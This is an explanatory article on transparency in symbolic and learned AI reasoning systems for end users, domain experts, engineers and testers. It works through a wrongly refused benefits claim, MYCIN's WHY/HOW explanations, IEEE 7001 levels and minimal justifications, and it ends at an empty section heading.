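# Transparency of symbolic and learned AI reasoning systems for users, domain experts, engineers and testers

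## What are symbolic and learned reasoners?

An AI reasoning system is a computer program that draws conclusions from information, for instance that a patient probably has a certain infection, or that a claimant has no right to a payment. Engineers build such systems in two main ways. For a symbolic reasoner, people write facts and rules in a formal language, and the program derives conclusions by applying the rules to the facts. For a learned reasoner, usually a neural network, training on data rather than hand-written rules determines how the program gets from question to answer. Hybrid reasoners, also called neurosymbolic systems, combine a learned component with a symbolic one.

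Symbolic reasoners peaked commercially in the 1980s as expert systems, and much business software still uses them in its rule engines. Learned reasoners dominate AI today. People who rely on, check, repair or test either kind often want to know how it arrived at an answer. A very common view is that they can find this out only with symbolic reasoners.

### How a symbolic reasoner works

A symbolic reasoner has a knowledge base, which holds the facts and rules, and an inference engine, which applies them. A fact is an unconditional statement, such as "switch 3 is up". A rule has the form "h if a and b and c". The engine needs only one principle, modus ponens, which lets it add the conclusion h once it has established the conditions a, b and c.

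David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, in the section *5.3 Propositional Definite Clauses*, illustrates this with the wiring of a house. Slightly simplified, some of the rules are these:

- Wire 5 is live if the outside supply is live.
- Wire 3 is live if wire 5 is live and circuit breaker 1 works.
- Wire 4 is live if wire 3 is live and switch 3 is up.
- Lamp 2 has power if wire 4 is live.
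- Lamp 2 is lit if it has power and works.

The facts are that the supply is live, the breaker works, switch 3 is up and lamp 2 works.

Forward chaining starts from the facts. The engine finds a rule whose conditions it has already established, adds the rule's conclusion to the facts, and repeats. Here it concludes in turn that wires 5, 3 and 4 are live, that lamp 2 has power, and that lamp 2 is lit. It stops when no rule yields anything new. Because each rule fires at most once, the work grows only in proportion to the size of the knowledge base, provided the program indexes its rules sensibly.

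Backward chaining starts from a question. To determine whether lamp 2 is lit, the engine finds a rule with that conclusion and replaces the question with the rule's conditions, which are that the lamp has power and that it works. It replaces each condition in the same way until only known facts remain. When several rules have the same conclusion, the engine has to search among them. Lamp 1, for example, hangs from a wire that can get current by two routes, depending on the position of two switches. If the first route fails, the engine tries the second, and if that fails too, it reports that it cannot prove the lamp is lit. Backward chaining uses only rules that bear on the question, but it may prove the same thing several times, and circular rules can make it loop forever unless the programmer guards against them.

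Both procedures are sound, so everything they derive follows logically from the knowledge base. This is a strong guarantee, but it does not ensure that the knowledge base describes the house correctly. As *5.3 Propositional Definite Clauses* stresses, the names of the statements mean nothing to the computer. A person chose "live_w5" to stand for a live wire, and only a person can notice that a rule about it is false.

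Rules this simple can never establish that something is *not* the case. Many real systems therefore add negation as failure (same textbook, *5.7 Complete Knowledge Assumption*), which means the engine treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it true. Nobody then has to list every switch that is down, but the method is safe only if the knowledge base contains everything relevant. Negation as failure also makes conclusions revisable. A rule can serve as a default with exceptions, which somebody has to think of and write in. A new fact can then trigger an exception and overturn an earlier conclusion.

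The knowledge in a symbolic reasoner usually comes from a specialist working with a programmer. The builders of MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program that advised doctors on infections, called this work knowledge engineering. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes it as mapping an expert's knowledge into a program's knowledge base. A symbolic reasoner therefore typically contains knowledge that a person has put into words, and lacks anything that person forgot to include.

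### How a learned reasoner works

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. It first turns its input into numbers. Each of its many layers then multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers called weights (or parameters), adds up the products, and passes the sums through simple functions. The last layer produces the output. At the start of training, the weights are more or less random. The training program compares the network's output with the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. What the network has learned is spread across the weights. Nobody chose their values, and an engineer who opens the file finds numbers rather than the sentences a knowledge base would contain.

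Language models, the networks behind chatbots, are the learned reasoners that matter most here. A language model takes a text, computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, appends it and starts again. These models grew from 117 million parameters in OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018 to 175 billion in GPT-3 in 2020 and a trillion in the Chinese model Kimi K2 in 2025 (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026). *Tracing the Data Trail*, the paper that reports these figures, also points out that the parameters do not, by default, link back to the training data. Even an investigator with every parameter and every training document has no index connecting them.

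Many current language models write a chain of thought, which is text produced between receiving a question and giving the answer. Each word becomes part of the input for the words after it, so this text can affect the answer. It can also closely resemble a derivation trace, the record of rules and facts that a symbolic reasoner leaves behind. The resemblance is partly superficial, because a sound inference engine cannot reach a conclusion that its rules do not support, while a language model can give an answer that does not follow from its chain of thought. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

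### Ana's claim

Suppose a benefits office decides claims with a symbolic reasoner and four rules:

- R1: a person whose income is under 20,000 has low income.
- R2: a person with low income who is resident and not excluded is eligible.
- R3: a student is excluded.
- R4: the office refuses an excluded person.

Ana earns 18,000, is a resident and a student, and has a child. The regulation behind the rules exempts students with children from the exclusion, but whoever wrote R3 left out the exemption, so the rule system refuses her.

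Suppose a second office gives a language model the full text of the regulation and Ana's file. The model's output is also a refusal, with a fluent paragraph of reasons.

Both answers are wrong, because Ana meets the income and residence conditions and the exemption covers her. The rule system erred because its rules omit the exemption, and a person who knows the regulation can find the faulty line. The language model had the exemption in its input and still produced a refusal. It has no such line to find, and its paragraph of reasons may or may not show what went wrong.

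The condition "not excluded" in R2 creates another problem. Under negation as failure, the engine treats Ana as not excluded whenever it cannot prove that she is excluded. If a clerk forgot to record that she is a student, the same four rules would declare her eligible. That result would be correct, but only because the missing fact happens to cancel out the effect of the missing exemption.

### Transparency and its neighbours

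Writers use terms such as "explainability" and "interpretability" inconsistently. *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), a risk-management framework from the US standards agency NIST, ties transparency to "what happened" in a system, explainability to "how" it made a decision and interpretability to "why". The white paper *Transparent AI* (2025) nearly swaps the last two, using "interpretability" for how a model functions internally and "explainability" for why it made a particular decision. Other writers treat the two as synonyms.

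The most workable usage is close to that of Hohensinner and colleagues. Transparency is the extent to which people can get information about a system and about how its outputs arose. Interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand a model by inspecting it directly. Explainability is the capacity to give people an understandable account of an output, by whatever means. Traceability is the ability to follow an output back to the facts, rules or data it came from. (Hohensinner and colleagues apply this last word mainly to training data; the wider sense lets it cover rule systems too.)

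A system can have some of these properties without others. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) gives the example of a simple linear regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs. A reasonably skilled user can see how it gets its result, so it is interpretable. Its weights will probably mean nothing to a layperson, so it is not explainable on its own, though a tool that puts the important weights into words can make it so. Secrecy is a separate matter. If the first office refuses to publish R1 to R4, Ana learns nothing from its system, even though the system is as interpretable as one can be. A company can also release every weight of a network, and readers may still understand little about why the network refused her.

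Some explanations do not report the steps that produced an answer. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an influential critique of the field's vocabulary, Lipton (2016) calls these explanations post-hoc and notes that human explanations may well be post-hoc too, because people may decide by one process and explain by another. A diagnostic program that points to similar past cases can still help a doctor, even if it reveals nothing about how it works. Post-hoc explanations can also mislead, particularly when someone has optimised them to sound plausible.

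### One answer and the whole system

Researchers distinguish a local understanding of why a system gave one answer from a global understanding of the whole system. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a rejected loan, where explaining the rejection does not lead to a global understanding of the program that issued it.

In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) define the distinction precisely for systems that take a list of features and output yes or no. A set of features is a *local sufficient reason* for one person's result if fixing those features at that person's values guarantees the result, whatever values the other features take. The set is a *global sufficient reason* if it is a local sufficient reason for every possible person.

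Under the office's rules, Ana's being a student is a local sufficient reason for the "no", because she would remain ineligible whatever her income, residence or family. Globally, eligibility under the rules depends only on low income, residence and student status, so having a child never makes a difference. The local reason is accurate and raises no suspicion, since students are generally excluded, but the global result would alert anyone who knows the regulation.

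Bassan and colleagues proved that whether the global or the local question is harder depends on the type of model. For linear models, a computer can find a smallest local sufficient reason quickly, but the global version is coNP-complete, which means that no fast general method exists unless a widely held conjecture is false. For decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions, the local version is hard and the global one is easy. The local version is also the harder one for neural networks. These results concern only this formal notion of explanation, and a short answer from a computer is not the same as a person's understanding. But they do undercut the idea that a model has a single degree of interpretability for every question.

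### Verification and validation

In engineering, verification means checking that a system meets its specification. Validation means checking that the system, and the specification itself, suit the real task. Under the definition that NIST takes from the quality standard ISO 9000, validation requires objective evidence that the requirements for "a specific intended use" have been fulfilled.

If the specification is R1 to R4, the rule system passes verification because it applies all four rules correctly, to Ana and to everyone else. It fails validation because the task was to apply the regulation, and the rules misstate it. If the office had named the regulation as its specification, the same refusal would count as a failure of verification, so the result of verification depends on which document the testers use. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra,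 Genevès and colleagues, 2026) warns of the same gap in hybrid reasoners, where a model may provably satisfy a formal specification and still fail to do what the user intended.

### The claim that symbolic means transparent

The usual claim, and an old one, is that symbolic reasoners are transparent and learned reasoners are opaque. The MYCIN team found that doctors could easily examine and criticise individual rules, and *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* credits this "transparency of the knowledge base" with helping the experts locate the sources of the program's errors. More recently, *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) describes symbolic representations as "inherently more transparent" and the internal decision-making of language models as impossible to audit.

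This view has some merit, since a caseworker can read and dispute R3 but can't do the same with a single weight in a language model. Even sympathetic authors add conditions, though. Saribatur and colleagues grant that rules and axioms may not be enough for people to understand a decision, especially when there are many rules full of distracting detail. Marra and colleagues regard hybrid systems as typically interpretable by design only where the complexity of the symbolic reasoning is bounded and symbols have the same meanings in the learned and symbolic parts.

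Lipton went further and denied that rule-based systems are intrinsically interpretable. He distinguished three meanings of "transparent". A model is simulatable if a person can hold all of it in mind and work through its calculation in reasonable time, decomposable if each part has an intuitive meaning, and algorithmically transparent if its training procedure is well understood, for instance because the procedure can be proved to settle on a unique solution. An unwieldy list of rules is not simulatable, and it may be harder to work through than a compact neural network. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) likewise counts a network made of a single artificial neuron as simulatable, but not a rule system with too many rules. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of supposedly readable models, had to cap the depth of its decision trees to keep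 them simulatable.

Ana's four rules easily pass Lipton's first test. A national benefits code with several thousand rules would fail it, although each rule might still be easy to read. So the claim looks strongest when small rule systems are compared with large networks, which is the example its defenders tend to use, and much weaker elsewhere. The claim also doesn't specify who the system is transparent to. Ana needs to know whether to appeal, but a listing of R1 to R4 does not show that the regulation has an exemption. The same listing is nearly ideal for the programmer who has to correct R3.

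## What does transparency mean for end users, domain experts, engineers and testers?

Ana and the programmer who has to correct R3 want different things from the same rule system, so a useful definition of transparency has to start with what a person is trying to do. Four groups matter most. End users act on a system's answer, like the caseworker who signs Ana's refusal, or are affected by it, like Ana herself. Domain experts, such as a lawyer who specialises in benefits, know the subject well enough to judge whether the system's knowledge is right. System engineers build, maintain and repair the system. Testers have to produce evidence that the system works, either before or during its use.

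A working definition of transparency for each group needs to state what question its members ask, what they must see to answer it, what form of presentation suits them, and how to test whether they got what they needed. The test is easy to leave out, but without it a system would count as transparent once it had documentation, even if that documentation didn't answer the group's question.

| Group | Question | What they must see | Suitable form | Test |
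|---|---|---|---|---|
| End users | Should I accept this answer, and what can I do if not? | The facts and reasons that decided this case, the system's limits, and the way to challenge it | A few plain sentences, plus answers to "what if?" questions | They accept right answers and dispute wrong ones more often than they would without it |
| Domain experts | Is what the system knows about my subject correct and complete? | Its rules or learned regularities, including gaps | Statements in the vocabulary of the field, and worked cases | They find errors that somebody has planted |
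| System engineers | Which part caused this behaviour, and what happens if I change it? | Internal steps, and links from outputs back to parts | Full, searchable traces and logs | They locate a known fault and repair it without breaking other cases |
| Testers | What shows that the system works, and where does it fail? | Requirements, correct results to compare with, and behaviour across many cases | Repeatable test runs and reports of failures | Their tests catch planted faults, and a second tester gets the same results |

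None of this mentions rules or neural networks, so the same definitions apply to both of the offices that refused Ana.

### Ana's case for each group

The first office's reason, that Ana is a student, is accurate but fails the end user's test, because she would probably accept it. The second office's paragraph of reasons might well mention the exemption. That would help Ana appeal, even if the paragraph was wrong about how the model reached its answer.

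The benefits lawyer can find the gap in R3 within a few minutes of reading. At the second office, it is unclear how the model applies the regulation, so the lawyer has to invent cases, such as students with and without children, and judge its answers.

An engineer at the first office can follow the trace from the refusal through R4 to R3. Changing R3 to "a student without children is excluded" makes Ana eligible without changing the outcome for childless students. It also makes the outcome depend on complete records, because under negation as failure the engine will treat a student as childless whenever a clerk forgets to record the child. An engineer at the second office would want to know whether the model overlooked the exemption, misread Ana's file or misunderstood a clause. Each fault needs a different repair, and the paragraph of reasons is weak evidence for any of them.

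A tester needs test cases with correct results worked out from the regulation rather than from R1 to R4. The case of a single student with a child then exposes the error at either office. The tester doesn't have to look inside either system, but may need to run the language model several times because it can answer the same case differently each time.

### Purposes, roles and communities

No published framework has exactly these four groups. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) instead starts from purposes and lists eight. A developer may want to debug a system. A user may want a general sense of how it will behave in unforeseen circumstances, or to check and challenge one decision. Society may want to become comfortable with a technology's strengths and limits. An expert may need to audit a trail of decisions after an accident, and somebody has to monitor and test for safety. The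 other two purposes benefit the company that deploys the system. An explanation can reassure people so that they keep using it, or steer them towards an action such as a purchase.

Weller is wary of those last two because the explanation benefits someone other than its audience. In a 1978 experiment, researchers trying to jump the queue at a library photocopier succeeded 60% of the time when they gave no reason, 94% when they said they were in a rush, and 93% when they said only that they had to make copies, which is not a real reason. A benefits office could likewise soothe claimants with an empty explanation, so Ana's satisfaction with an explanation is poor evidence that it has served her.

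Measuring understanding directly is harder. Weller reports a proposal to ask people to predict the system's output for given inputs, and adds the idea of having a person explain the system to a newcomer and then testing the newcomer. Both methods are better suited to testing a general grasp of a system than to testing whether Ana understands her own refusal. She could predict refusals for students perfectly and never suspect that hers was wrong.

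Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, sorted people by their relation to a machine learning system, and found six roles:

- Creators own or build the system.
- Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs.
- Executors make decisions informed by those outputs.
- Decision-subjects bear the consequences.
- Data-subjects are the people whose personal data trained it.
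- Examiners audit, test or investigate it.

The roles in their loan application example carry over easily to the benefits office. Ana is a decision-subject, the clerk who enters her file is an operator, and the senior official who decided how the office would use the output is an executor. All three are end users, but the clerk wants to enter the right data, the official wants good decisions, and Ana wants to contest one. Their interests can also conflict. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a lender may not want applicants to understand the system too well, in case they game it.

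They also distinguish between explaining an output and disclosing a system's inner workings and training data. They argue that operators, executors and decision-subjects mainly need explanations, while creators and examiners need both. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, adopted the six roles and matched them to questions. Operators ask what the system does, and creators ask how it does it. Executors, examiners and decision-subjects ask why, and Zednik argues that they need an answer about the features of the world that the system responds to, rather than about its internals. This seems right for Ana, who can use a statement about her studies and her child but not the names of the variables that represent them.

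The five researchers who proposed the six roles also tried a coarser division. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) describes four communities: developers, theorists who study how neural networks work, ethicists (a broad group that includes lawyers, journalists and policy-makers), and users. It suggests that developers and theorists concentrate on verification and so prefer explanations drawn from a system's inner workings, while users and ethicists care more about validation, for which post-hoc explanations are often good enough.

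Preece and colleagues acknowledged that this risked overgeneralising, and Ana's case shows how. She does want validation, since her complaint is that the office applied the wrong rule. But the engineer who has to repair R3 needs validation too, because verifying the program against its four rules would reveal nothing to repair. Testers have to do both verification and validation. The claim plausibly describes what people in each community tend to look at first, but it is a much less plausible guide to what they need.

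### The IEEE standard

IEEE 7001-2021, the *Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, is the most concrete attempt to turn transparency into requirements. IEEE (2022), an international association of engineers, published it in March of that year. "Autonomous systems" here include robots, vehicles, chatbots, medical advice programs and loan software, whether they run on hand-written algorithms or machine learning.

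*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), an account by the standard's drafters, defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest (neither false nor deceptive), relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented at a level of abstraction and in a form meaningful to the recipient. A slightly later draft uses "truthful" instead of "honest". Because designers can supply the information, a manual or a record of design decisions counts, as does information the system produces.

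The explanation "You are a student" meets all three conditions, but it doesn't help Ana see that the refusal is wrong. The language model's paragraph of reasons easily meets the third condition, but it meets the second only if those reasons actually influenced the refusal, and Ana has no way to tell whether they did.

The standard has five groups of stakeholders: users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Engineers are absent because the drafters treat designers, builders and operators as those who apply the standard, and stakeholders as those who benefit from it. Domain experts have no group of their own either.

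Each group has its own scale from 0, no transparency, to 5. A level describes a property that an assessor can find to be present or absent. Level 1 is roughly what a well-designed system already offers or could easily add, and some of the higher levels depended on unfinished research when the drafters wrote. For robots, Winfield and colleagues set out abbreviated versions of two of the scales:

| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
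|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
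| 4 | A "what would you do if …?" function | The log also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative because reconstructing an accident requires everything from the lower levels too. The users' levels are not cumulative, so a designer may offer the simulation instead of the manual. At higher levels, users can interact with the system more conversationally, while investigators get more complete information. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* justifies the investigators' higher levels by noting that simple event recorders in driverless cars had shown what went wrong in an accident but not why.

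Level 4 for users is the most interesting for Ana. If she could ask the first office's system what it would decide if she had no child, it would still refuse her. A parent who had heard of the exemption would find that suspicious. For investigators, a rule engine that stores its derivation traces easily meets level 4. An office using a language model could appear to comply by logging the paragraph of reasons, but the log would be misleading if the paragraph was unfaithful.

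A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group, which is a very low bar. Winfield and colleagues concede that calling a system "compliant" without further detail would be misleading, and want a separate level reported for each group. Their example is a fictional hospital cleaning robot. Its makers choose level 3 for investigators but only level 2 for users, because the robot has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. I think it is a merit of the scheme that makers have to say why a higher level is unnecessary.

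One weakness of the levels is that an assessor checks whether a feature exists, not whether anyone understood it. In *Mind The Gap*, Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) tested the levels for users on people who would have to implement them. They interviewed 22 designers, including engineers and product managers, and showed each of them one scenario (credit scoring or the moderation of online videos) and one of levels 1 to 3. Four found the level appropriate, half found it appropriate only under certain conditions, and seven did not find it appropriate. A software engineer complained that nobody could say whether level 1 had been met without knowing who the users were and what they needed to know. The sample was small, most participants worked in France, and the study measured designers' opinions rather than users' understanding. But the engineer's complaint is fair, and it applies to any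 definition of transparency that doesn't require testing whether users understand.

Winfield and colleagues left open whether a deep neural network is transparent if people can inspect every part of it and still not understand its overall behaviour. Under their definition, the answer should be no for most recipients, since the information isn't in a form that means anything to them. A few researchers with the right tools might be an exception.

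### A shared vocabulary from ISO/IEC

ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (November 2025), is a 45-page catalogue of the kinds of information that people might disclose about an AI system, with notes on which stakeholders' objectives each kind serves. The catalogue has four tiers: the system's social and environmental context, the system as a whole, the models inside it, and the datasets. In the 2024 draft, the system tier includes intended purposes, functional limitations, logging, access to internal elements, and the processes for verification and validation. The dataset tier covers where data came from and what biases it has.

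This mostly helps with the second part of each definition, what people must see. An engineer can ask a supplier for the functional limitations and the validation process instead of "transparency", a request so vague that the supplier might answer it with a brochure. Serwano, a consultant at the British standards body BSI, describes the draft in the post *BS EN ISO/IEC 12792* as a starting point for discussion and a basis for standards in particular industries, not a detailed analysis. A catalogue also can't supply knowledge that nobody has. A warning that R3 ignores the exemption for parents would belong under "functional limitations", but whoever wrote R3 didn't know that it did.

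### Where testers fit

Testers seldom get their own category. Weller lists testing as a purpose without saying who does it. Tomsett and colleagues group safety-testers with auditors as examiners, even though testers look at outputs a system might produce and auditors at outputs it has already produced. Preece and colleagues treat testing as one of the developers' motives. The IEEE standard includes certifiers, but at the lower levels they review a manufacturer's evidence of verification and validation, which someone else has to produce.

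*Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (edited by Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019) reports on a German research seminar about software that controls physical devices such as cars. One working group there defined an explanation relative to its audience. A representation of some information explains something to a target group if working through the representation makes any representative member of that group understand it. In the group's example, a car's navigation system routes the car off the motorway and back on at the next junction. The log of traffic messages, which includes an accident report, explains this to an engineer, but the average driver needs the same information as a symbol on the map or a short text.

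A second working group, on testing, added a goal to the definition, so that one can measure an explanation's quality by what it helps the tester or developer do, such as remove a bug. This is a better criterion than whether they feel they understand, and it also applies to the other three groups.

The testing group also suggested that, for a failed test of a program whose code is available, an explanation could show the smallest difference between a run that passes and a run that fails. In the benefits example, the test passes for a childless student because the system correctly refuses the benefit under the regulation. The test fails for an otherwise identical student with a child. Since the child is the only difference, the tester can see that the problem involves the exemption. This comparison works for both the language model and the rules, and with the rules it can also identify the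 faulty line.

Even in this report, testers are the named audience for only two of the four sample scenarios. The explanations of failed tests are for developers and managers. That division makes some sense, since part of a tester's job is to report faults to people who can fix them, but it leaves out what testers need before any test has failed. They have to know which methods suit the system and what the right answer is for each case. Software engineers call the difficulty of knowing the right answer the oracle problem. In Ana's case the regulation is the oracle and somebody has to interpret it, so the tester depends on a domain expert. The seminar's participants listed as an open challenge the explanation of test results when nobody can write the specification in advance, and gave machine learning as their example.

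Some testing goals require little insight into how a system works. Weller suggests that if a self-driving car passes thorough safety tests and accidents are extremely rare, it may make sense to allow it on the roads without full transparency, because transparency here is only a means to safety. This position is attractive to testers if the tests resemble the conditions of use, but it doesn't much help an engineer who has to explain one of the rare accidents.

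### Builders who disagree about the audience

These distinctions are still unsettled in practice. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at a large technology organisation who had built multi-agent tools or prototypes that they or their colleagues used at work. In multi-agent systems, several language models divide up a task and pass messages to one another. Eight of the participants had technical jobs, and five worked in roles such as design or product management.

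Participants disagreed about whom transparency was for. One thought it was too early to offer users much transparency, and wanted developers to see the inner workings for debugging. Another worried mainly that users don't know a tool's limits. A third said that companies announce everything a product can do but very rarely what it can't. Others wanted transparency for both developers and users, either through detailed visibility for developers who need to isolate a bug and short summaries for users, or through a step-by-step log that both could consult. Participants who dealt with compliance cared most about tracing where an answer and its data came from.

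Much of this disagreement goes away once it is clear which audience each demand comes from. People use a log of every message between agents and a plain statement of limits to answer different questions, so the two don't compete. The remaining dispute is about priorities, and Naik and colleagues found that timing complicates it. One participant described a catch-22 in which transparency matters for long-term trust but isn't a central concern early on, because people deciding whether to adopt a system first want proof that it works. Another said that developers usually start to think about transparency when something goes wrong. By then, a system without logs may have lost the information they want. The study doesn't show what users would put first, since every participant was also a builder and nobody was in Ana's position.

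### Roles, expertise and need

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez et al., 2021) argues against inferring people's needs from their roles, because doing so confuses what a person knows with what that person needs. These schemes assume that creators need detailed debugging tools because they know machine learning, but an auditor with much less technical knowledge might want the same detail. A doctor and a patient both count as "consumers" of a diagnostic system but need very different explanations. Role-based schemes also treat roles as fixed, while people change jobs and grow familiar with a system, which changes what they need.

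Their alternative describes people's knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge can be formal (theory from textbooks), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (lived experience), and it can concern machine learning, the subject matter or the wider social setting. The three layers of need are long-term goals, shorter-term objectives and the immediate tasks that serve them. Suresh and colleagues applied the scheme to 58 papers on interpretability and found it could describe the people and needs in all of them, often in more detail than the original labels did.

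The objection does weaken the four definitions if one reads them as types of people. Suppose Ana takes her refusal to an advice charity. The adviser asks whether to appeal, which is an end user's question, but knows the regulation as well as the benefits lawyer does and could read R3 without help. If the charity then submits a dozen invented claims to see how the office treats students with children, it is doing a tester's work. Ana also knows things that no lawyer does, such as whether the file describes her household correctly.

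The definitions work much better as descriptions of tasks. The question and the test depend on what somebody is trying to do, and they stay the same whoever does it. An explanation that leads Ana or her adviser to accept a wrong refusal has failed. Only the suitable form depends on what the person knows, so the entries in that column are defaults. Plain sentences suit Ana and the text of R3 suits the adviser, while both may suit a caseworker who has spent ten years with the regulation and a week with the software.

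## What does a symbolic reasoner's trace show, and what does it leave out?

The first office's refusal of Ana takes three lines to write out in full:

1. Ana is a student (a fact from her file).
2. Ana is excluded (from line 1, by R3).
3. The office refuses Ana (from line 2, by R4).

Each line of a symbolic reasoner's derivation trace is either a stored fact or follows from an earlier line by a named rule, so anyone can check it. The trace is also faithful, because it lists the rules the engine actually applied.

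Real engines usually record more than this. A forward-chaining engine would also have used R1 to conclude that Ana has low income, a conclusion irrelevant to the refusal. A backward-chaining engine would have recorded the rules it tried without success. Someone therefore has to decide which parts of the record answer each question, and the builders of the medical program MYCIN developed an influential way to do this.

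### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

MYCIN used backward chaining and asked the doctor for facts it could not derive. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule as Lisp code. The team then realised that an English version would help doctors see why the program was asking a question. Randall Davis renamed the command WHY, let users repeat it to move further up the chain of reasoning, and added a HOW command to move down.

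Both commands use a record called the history tree, which Scott, Clancey and colleagues described in *Methods for Generating Explanations* (1977). Each node represents a goal, such as establishing the identity of an organism. The node stores whether the program asked the user or tried rules, which rules succeeded, and why the others failed. If checking a rule's conditions raises a new goal, the program adds it below the goal it was using the rule to achieve.

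In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, the program displays Rule 037 and lists three of its conditions as already established, including that the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and rod-shaped. If the infection did not come from the hospital, the rule gives strong evidence, 0.8 on a scale where 1 is certain, that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY shows that Rule 003 uses the family to help determine the organism's identity. The doctor can also type HOW to see how a condition was established, which leads to the rule that inferred it or, for the gram stain, to the doctor's own answer to question 11.

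If the program asked a clerk at the benefits office whether Ana is a student, the clerk could type WHY and see R3. Typing WHY again would lead to R4 and the decision on Ana's claim. After the refusal, typing HOW would lead back to the student entry in her file, where a clerk who had ticked the wrong box would find the mistake.

### Reducing a trace to a justification

A justification leaves out the steps and keeps only the facts and rules they rest on. Let K be the knowledge base, including the facts of the case, and let c be a conclusion that K entails, meaning that c must be true if everything in K is true. A subset J of K is a justification for c if:

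- J entails c, and
- no proper subset of J entails c.

*Finding Good Proofs for Description Logic Entailments Using Recursive Quality Measures* (Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a radical abstraction, a proof that goes from the stated sentences to the conclusion in a single step. J is minimal in that nothing in it is superfluous, but another justification for the same conclusion may have fewer members.

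The deletion algorithm finds one justification:

1. Start with J equal to K.
2. Take out an item that you have not yet tested.
3. Run the reasoner on what remains. If c still follows, leave the item out for good. If it doesn't, put the item back.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no untested item remains.

Ana's knowledge base has eight items, and c is "the office refuses Ana":

| Item taken out | Does the refusal still follow? | Result |
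|---|---|---|
| Income is 18,000 | Yes | Leave out |
| Resident | Yes | Leave out |
| Student | No | Put back |
| Has a child | Yes | Leave out |
| R1 (low income) | Yes | Leave out |
| R2 (eligibility) | Yes | Leave out |
| R3 (students excluded) | No | Put back |
| R4 (excluded people refused) | No | Put back |

The justification consists of the student fact, R3 and R4. One pass is enough because, in ordinary logic, removing statements never creates new conclusions. An item that was needed when the algorithm tested it will still be needed after later deletions.

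The result shows that income played no part, so Ana doesn't need to send in more payslips. The child played no part either, which is the error in the rules. But a justification lists only what affected the outcome, so it omits this clue to the error along with everything else that had no effect.

A conclusion can also have several justifications. Suppose a further rule excludes people who apply late, and Ana did. The refusal then follows from her being a student and, independently, from her being late. If the algorithm tests the student fact first, it will discard it and return the justification based on lateness, even if the engine actually used R3. That answer would be logically correct but unfaithful to the run. Starting from the items in the trace instead of the whole of K avoids the problem and needs only three tests instead of eight. Ana would still want to know both justifications,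 because if she overturned one, the other would keep her refused. (Engineers who want to remove a wrong conclusion need all of them for the same reason.)

With negation as failure, an answer can depend on a missing record. If Ana's file omitted the fact that she is a student, the algorithm would justify finding her eligible by listing her income, her residence, R1 and R2. The list would not show that her eligibility depends on the missing record, because a justification can contain only what is in the knowledge base.

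### Why, why not, and what would change it

*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020), a survey by researchers at the telecoms company Ericsson, sorts explanations into three kinds by the questions they answer. The first kind explains why the system reached an outcome. The second explains why it did not reach a different one, or what would have happened with different information. The third explains how to modify the system so that it gives a better outcome from the same information.

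A trace or a justification answers the first question, but it can't answer "Why isn't Ana eligible?", because the engine never derived eligibility and has no derivation to display. To answer that, the program has to find every rule that could have concluded that Ana is eligible and report what blocked each one. Here the only such rule is R2. Ana meets its conditions on income and residence but fails "not excluded". MYCIN could also answer this kind of question. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it named the one rule that could have concluded streptococcus and the condition that failed, that the organism be round. This works well when there is one candidate rule, but when there are forty, the user gets forty failures and has to work out which of them matter.

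To answer "what if?", someone changes the facts and runs the system again. Tong's *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System* describes a translation program that did this by returning to a stored point in its run, resetting some values and continuing from there. For Ana, the only change to her file that would help is to stop being a student. That follows from the system's rules, but it is bad advice because the regulation entitles her to the benefit as a student.

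She needs the third kind of answer, that someone should add the exemption to R3. Čyras and colleagues found that explanations of this kind were still uncommon in symbolic reasoning, and there is a good reason for that. The program can work out which edits to the rules would make Ana eligible, but deleting R3 altogether is one of them, and choosing the right edit requires checking the regulation.

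### Correct rules with no recorded reason

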